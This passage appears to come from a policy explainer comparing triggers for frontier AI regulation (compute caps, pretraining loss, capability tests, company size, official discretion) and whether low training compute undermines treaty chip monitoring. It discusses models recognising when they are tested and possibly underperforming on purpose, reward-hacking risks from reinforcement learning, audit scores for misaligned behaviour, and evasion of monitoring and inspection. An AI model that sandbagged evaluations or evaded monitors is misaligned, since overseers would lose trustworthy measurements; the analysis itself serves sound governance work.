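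Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz lists other provisions that go further than Larsen and Dean's proposal: minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before companies may use new models for AI research, and possibly absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance.

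Quarterly revision would avoid the slow updates that have troubled other compute rules. A trigger based on the five fastest laboratories would also adjust as the industry changes, although it would miss a dangerous sixth laboratory. But the law would give wide discretion to an office that decided in August that the Hugging Face intrusion did not require a report. The office would have to judge how fast each laboratory was moving and whether the laboratory's staff had labelled thousands of computing jobs correctly.

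The cap's scope will matter as much as its size. Focal News describes the cap as a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, while Data Governance Signal describes it as a limit on building more capable systems. Human researchers' work on a better model falls under Data Governance Signal's broader description, but perhaps not under Focal News's.

Supporters of SB 27 include some employees of the companies it would restrain, such as Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, likes other parts of the bill but worries about using a fraction of compute as the measure. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago because he would have been too worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a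 year away. On California's usual calendar, however, SB 27 would take effect in January 2028, a year later than the start date used in Larsen and Dean's estimate.

### Do low training totals defeat verification?

The treaties depend on inspectors finding any group of chips large enough to matter. On December 5, 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, backslashN argued on LessWrong that this was "really bad news" for such agreements, and for Plan A in particular. The post is short and ends with the hope that its author has misunderstood. The argument needs four premises:

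1. Developers can train models at the frontier with about 10^26 operations or fewer.
2. A developer can perform that many operations on chips that inspectors will not find.
3. That developer can obtain the necessary methods.
4. A developer who matches today's frontier in secret can defeat the purpose of the agreement.

If all four are true, monitoring chips cannot do what the treaties need it to do.

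Premise 1 is only partly established. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with larger totals for Mythos and Fable. He guesses that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, and that matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. He also expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, far above the level in the premise. That is a quarter of his earlier guess, though he now assumes a different number format.

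Premise 2 depends on how many chips a developer who cheats can hide. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish a training run in one year, with the chips running at 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed, and how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a site of roughly that size.

| Training run | H100s needed for a year | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 80,000 | Easy |
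| 10^26 | 8,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^25 | 800 | Unclear |
| 10^24 | 80 | Possibly quite difficult |

Outsiders had put some of Anthropic's models in the first row. Anthropic's disclosure moves a secret copy of those models to the second row, which is still visible. With threefold gains each year, the number of chips would fall from 8,000 to about 900 in two years and 100 in four.

A government might hide far more. A commenter on Larsen's post quotes Plan A's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. If they worked together efficiently, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in two days and 10^27 in about three weeks. Plan A therefore already assumed that a secret project could train a frontier-sized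 model, so the disclosure changes this part of its case very little.

**Premise 3 holds for Plan A, but much less for MIRI's treaty.** Plan A would publish the methods. MIRI's draft would make publishing them illegal, so a secret project would have to steal or discover them. An entirely new kind of AI that needed little compute would get around both plans. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a* replies that sudden advances that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare.

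Premise 4 does not distinguish copying the frontier from moving beyond it. A training run of 10^26 operations would use less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing. Part of the rest pays for experiments to find out which methods work at scale. If Larsen's estimate of the effect of research compute is roughly right, a secret project with a hundredth of a leading company's chips would fall far behind in finding new methods. It would also need chips to run its models, particularly if thousands of AI agents did the research. For now, original research at the frontier needs large clusters, which inspectors can find.

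However, copying is enough for some dangers, such as attacks on hospitals' computers. Low training totals are therefore a strong argument against a treaty meant to keep today's most dangerous abilities from spreading, but a weaker one against a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes, more modestly, that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause cannot last as long. That seems right, and it strengthens MIRI's case for restricting research. The less compute a frontier model needs, the more a treaty depends on keeping the methods from spreading, and Plan A would publish those methods.

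## Proposed replacements: test results, company size, prediction error and official discretion

Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for ordinary safety laws as well as for treaties. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest account of his argument in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws largely assumed that more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs.

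Critics of compute thresholds have proposed four main replacements: a model's prediction error, its test results, the size of the company that made it, and the judgement of officials. These differ in what they measure, when a developer can know that a rule covers it, who can check that, and how quickly they would go out of date.

### Prediction error

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to compare their models by pretraining loss. He published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on November 22, although they would help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were urgent.

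A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(i)

where n is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, the name Pachocki uses, is e^L. It is 2 in this case, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732.

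Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

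They may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken nearly a year and a half.

A loss limit has a large advantage over a compute threshold because better training methods do not loosen it. A developer that learns to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the computation still faces the same limit. The developer also learns the result fairly early, since it can forecast the loss from smaller training runs and measure it before reinforcement learning begins. However, it can predict the number of operations with more certainty than the loss.

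Loss would be harder for outsiders to check than Pachocki's single scale suggests. OpenAI measures it on its own private code, and Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same document and each has a total loss of 1,500. If one splits the document into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. If the limit were between those values, only the second model would seem to have crossed it.

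Dividing by the number of characters would remove that difference, and people at OpenAI replied to Davidmanheim that such adjustments were easy. Finding a shared text is harder, because it must be one that no company has trained on. An auditor would therefore have to keep the text secret and test each company's raw model on it.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

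He mainly objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
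| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but the last scores about 10 points higher than the first. A loss limit of 0.89 for OpenAI would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so a high loss is poor evidence that a model is weak.

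A loss limit would therefore go out of date whenever post-training improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only the loss would have missed most of the company's progress between the two models.

Anthropic's 2026 figures fit Pachocki's idea better. 机器之心 gives the loss and score for seven models, from Fable 5 (0.250 and 169.9) to an internal model from November (0.225 and 186.3). Ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by score, except that an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly below it. Loss seems to rank models well when one company has given them similar post-training. But this order is also roughly chronological, so many measures that change steadily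 over time would have ranked the models nearly as well.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could easily raise the loss. They could change how they shrink the model's adjustments late in training, add a second training objective, or use a method that does not predict the next token at all. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. By contrast, to lower a general capability score, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie to an auditor. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most measures, but agrees that a developer determined to sabotage it could do so easily.

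The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. He compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit where lower scores are better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

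OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Four audit scores cannot settle which danger is greater, but they do show that limiting one stage of training can make another stage riskier. A regulator who checked only whether developers stayed within the limit would not see that added risk.

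Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects to all limits on finished models because a company that stops at the limit can keep collecting better methods. He prefers Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap the share of compute spent on capabilities.

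### Test results

Two of Kaplan's additions are tests of what a model can do. A capability threshold triggers action when a model has a specified ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm is allowed to be. It advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide individual cases.

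Suppose a government will accept at most one extra deadly attack per 1,000 years because of a model, and expects 50 people a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.001 / 50, or one in 50,000. Someone still has to work out which test result corresponds to that increase.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. If each group had 100 people, and 10 succeeded with the model and 5 without it, the difference could easily be chance. Such a trial is far too small to detect an effect of one in 50,000, so experts have to judge how success in the simulation relates to success in a real attack. The threshold measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it still depends on a proxy.

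Tests also go out of date. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to 100 per cent that their results no longer show which is better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits to saturation in two years on SWE-bench, which measures how well they fix real software bugs. On CORE-Bench, which measures how well they reproduce published research, they went from about 20 per cent to saturation in fifteen months.

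Capability indexes try to get around this by combining tests of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supplies the method behind Epoch AI's index. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, raising C from D to D + 2 lifts the score from 50 to 88 per cent. Raising it by another 4, to D + 6, adds only 12 points, and a few faulty questions could hide much of the last gain. A harder test, with a higher D, can measure it. As long as some models have taken both tests, researchers can put the results on one scale.

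A legal threshold on that scale would keep marking the same level of capability as algorithms became more efficient, because the scale measures what the model does. But models would reach it sooner than the earlier trend implied. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The law would also have to specify the index and who runs it. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

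For some abilities, nobody has a harder test ready. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours of work, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have determined whether a model had reached it. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, models would go from 16 hours to 40 in just over five months.

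Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. On November 16, 2026, METR described an investigation of 19 alignment tests, which check how a model behaves, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from developers. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of results, unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent, but the rate at which models recognised the test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent.

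These figures make a low score on a capability test less reassuring, because a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly on it, though they do not show that any model has done so. A score above a capability threshold is therefore more trustworthy than a score below it.

Tests require a trained model, so duties that must begin earlier, such as protecting the model from theft, need a different trigger. Testing partly trained versions would give some warning, except about abilities that appear only in post-training.

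### Company size

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating AI developers rather than individual models. The rules would cover a company based on a feature such as its revenue or its spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from how a company works as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses its own models internally, and rules about single models are poorly suited to those activities.

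Such a trigger would have suited the Hugging Face intrusion better than SB 53's compute threshold did, because it would not have depended on how many operations OpenAI used to train its models. The state would still have needed a wider definition of an incident.

Companies can predict their spending from their budgets, so they would usually know months ahead that the law was about to cover them. Auditors already check company accounts, which makes revenue the easiest of these measures to verify. Research spending is harder to verify because it takes judgement to decide whether an engineer's salary counts as research or customer support. But revenue is a worse guide to which companies develop advanced AI. A supermarket chain with billions in sales would meet SB 53's revenue threshold, and only the separate compute threshold keeps it outside the law.

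The hardest case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is a small company with a strong distilled model. Suppose a firm with 15 employees spends $4 million a year on research and has no revenue. It pays for answers from a leading model, uses them to train an open model with 32 billion parameters, and puts the result online. The computing costs very little, as DeepSeek's distillation showed. The firm is far below any plausible size threshold, but anyone can download its model, including people who want to attack a hospital.

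A company-based rule would still cover the company that sold the answers, and could require it to look for customers who buy answers in bulk and refuse to serve them. This is an advantage over a rule about training runs, because preventing distillation depends on how a company treats its customers. But it would not work if the teacher were an open model, or if its developer were in a country that does not enforce the law.

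If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and each operation becomes a quarter cheaper, the cost of a given capability falls by three quarters a year. A capability that once cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million three years later, and many more small firms could afford it. A fixed spending threshold would still cover frontier companies, whose budgets are growing, but it would miss more and more of those that can reproduce earlier frontier capabilities. A spending threshold therefore suits dangers that appear first in the largest laboratories, such as AI that speeds up its own development. For capabilities that are already dangerous in today's models, it goes out of date at least as fast as a compute threshold, because falling chip prices weaken it in addition to the algorithmic progress that weakens both.

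### Official discretion

In June 2026 the US government acted against particular models, although no statute set a threshold. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

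Official discretion can be used more quickly and more broadly than any other trigger in this section. The government did not have to show that a model had passed 10^26 operations or a given test score, so a developer could not have avoided coverage through more efficient training.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, whatever the order calls it. An ordinary licensing law would specify what companies have to prove, how long a decision takes and how they can appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

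If officials restrict models without published criteria, a developer can't know in advance whether the government will object to its model, and competitors can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike. Outsiders also can't judge whether officials chose the right models. If officials restrict two models and later restore them, for example, nobody outside government can tell whether those two were harmless or whether a third should have been restricted as well. With a published threshold, critics can at least count the capable models below it and the harmless ones above it.

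Official discretion doesn't rely on a number that can go out of date, but it becomes less reliable when officials lose expertise or their priorities change, as American priorities did over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. The EU limits this by requiring the Commission to consider written criteria when it designates a model and by letting the provider ask for reconsideration.

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed that same June about whether legal standards should use FLOP at all. Achiam criticised such standards, and Shavit defended them as protection for small models. But most criticism of compute thresholds concerns the dangerous models they miss. For example, a university group that trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens uses about 8.4 × 10^21 operations, and can show with one multiplication that this is less than a thousandth of the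 EU's threshold. A capability threshold might require the group to pay for tests to prove that its model is harmless, and if the decision were left to official discretion, the group would have to trust that nobody in government took an interest.

### Combining triggers

The table uses four invented cases to show that the triggers fail in different ways. It assumes a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a size threshold of $100 million in yearly research spending, and a loss limit near the current frontier.

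| Case | Compute | Company size | Loss | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm distils a dangerous model | Misses | Misses | Misses | Cover it, if someone tests it |
| Large laboratory trains a dangerous model with 8 × 10^24 operations | Misses | Covers | Depends on the model's loss | Cover it |
| Start-up trains a harmless model with 2 × 10^25 operations | Covers | Exempts | Exempts | Exempt it, after testing |
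| Large laboratory trains a harmless small model | Exempts | Covers | Exempts | Exempt it, after testing |

A legislature can apply a rule to models that meet both of two triggers ("and") or at least one of them ("or"). Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 6 of the dangerous models and 30 of the harmless ones, and a company-size threshold covers 7 of the dangerous models and 20 of the harmless ones. If the two thresholds' errors are independent, the combinations give roughly these results.

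| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 6 of 10 | 30 of 90 |
| Size only | 7 of 10 | 20 of 90 |
| Compute and size | 4 of 10 | 7 of 90 |
| Compute or size | 9 of 10 | 43 of 90 |

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute threshold and the revenue test. This spares small companies, but a developer that should be covered escapes if either test misses it. SB 1047 combined compute and cost in the same way. The EU's conditions are mostly alternatives, so a model can come under the strict rules through either its training compute or designation.

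The figure of 9 out of 10 is too high if both triggers fail for the same reason. A cheap distilled model escapes the compute threshold because training it takes few operations, and it escapes the size threshold because a small firm can afford to train it. If the 3 dangerous models that the size threshold misses are all among the 4 that the compute threshold misses, a rule that applies when either threshold is met covers only 7, no more than the size threshold alone. A legislature gains more from pairing triggers that fail for different reasons, such as company size and test results.

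It can also use the triggers in sequence. Suppose everyone covered by "compute or size" in the table has to notify the government and test their models, and heavier duties apply only to models that fail. If the tests identify 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the heavier duties apply to about 7 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones, compared with 4 dangerous and 7 harmless when the rule requires both compute and size. However, the developers of 43 harmless models have to carry out tests.

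A minimum level of compute, below which no duties apply, would reduce that burden and give small developers the certainty that Shavit wants. It would also exempt the small firm with the distilled model, unless officials could designate a model below the minimum. A narrow power to do this, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would affect very few small developers. But someone would first have to find the dangerous model, and people might already have downloaded it by then.
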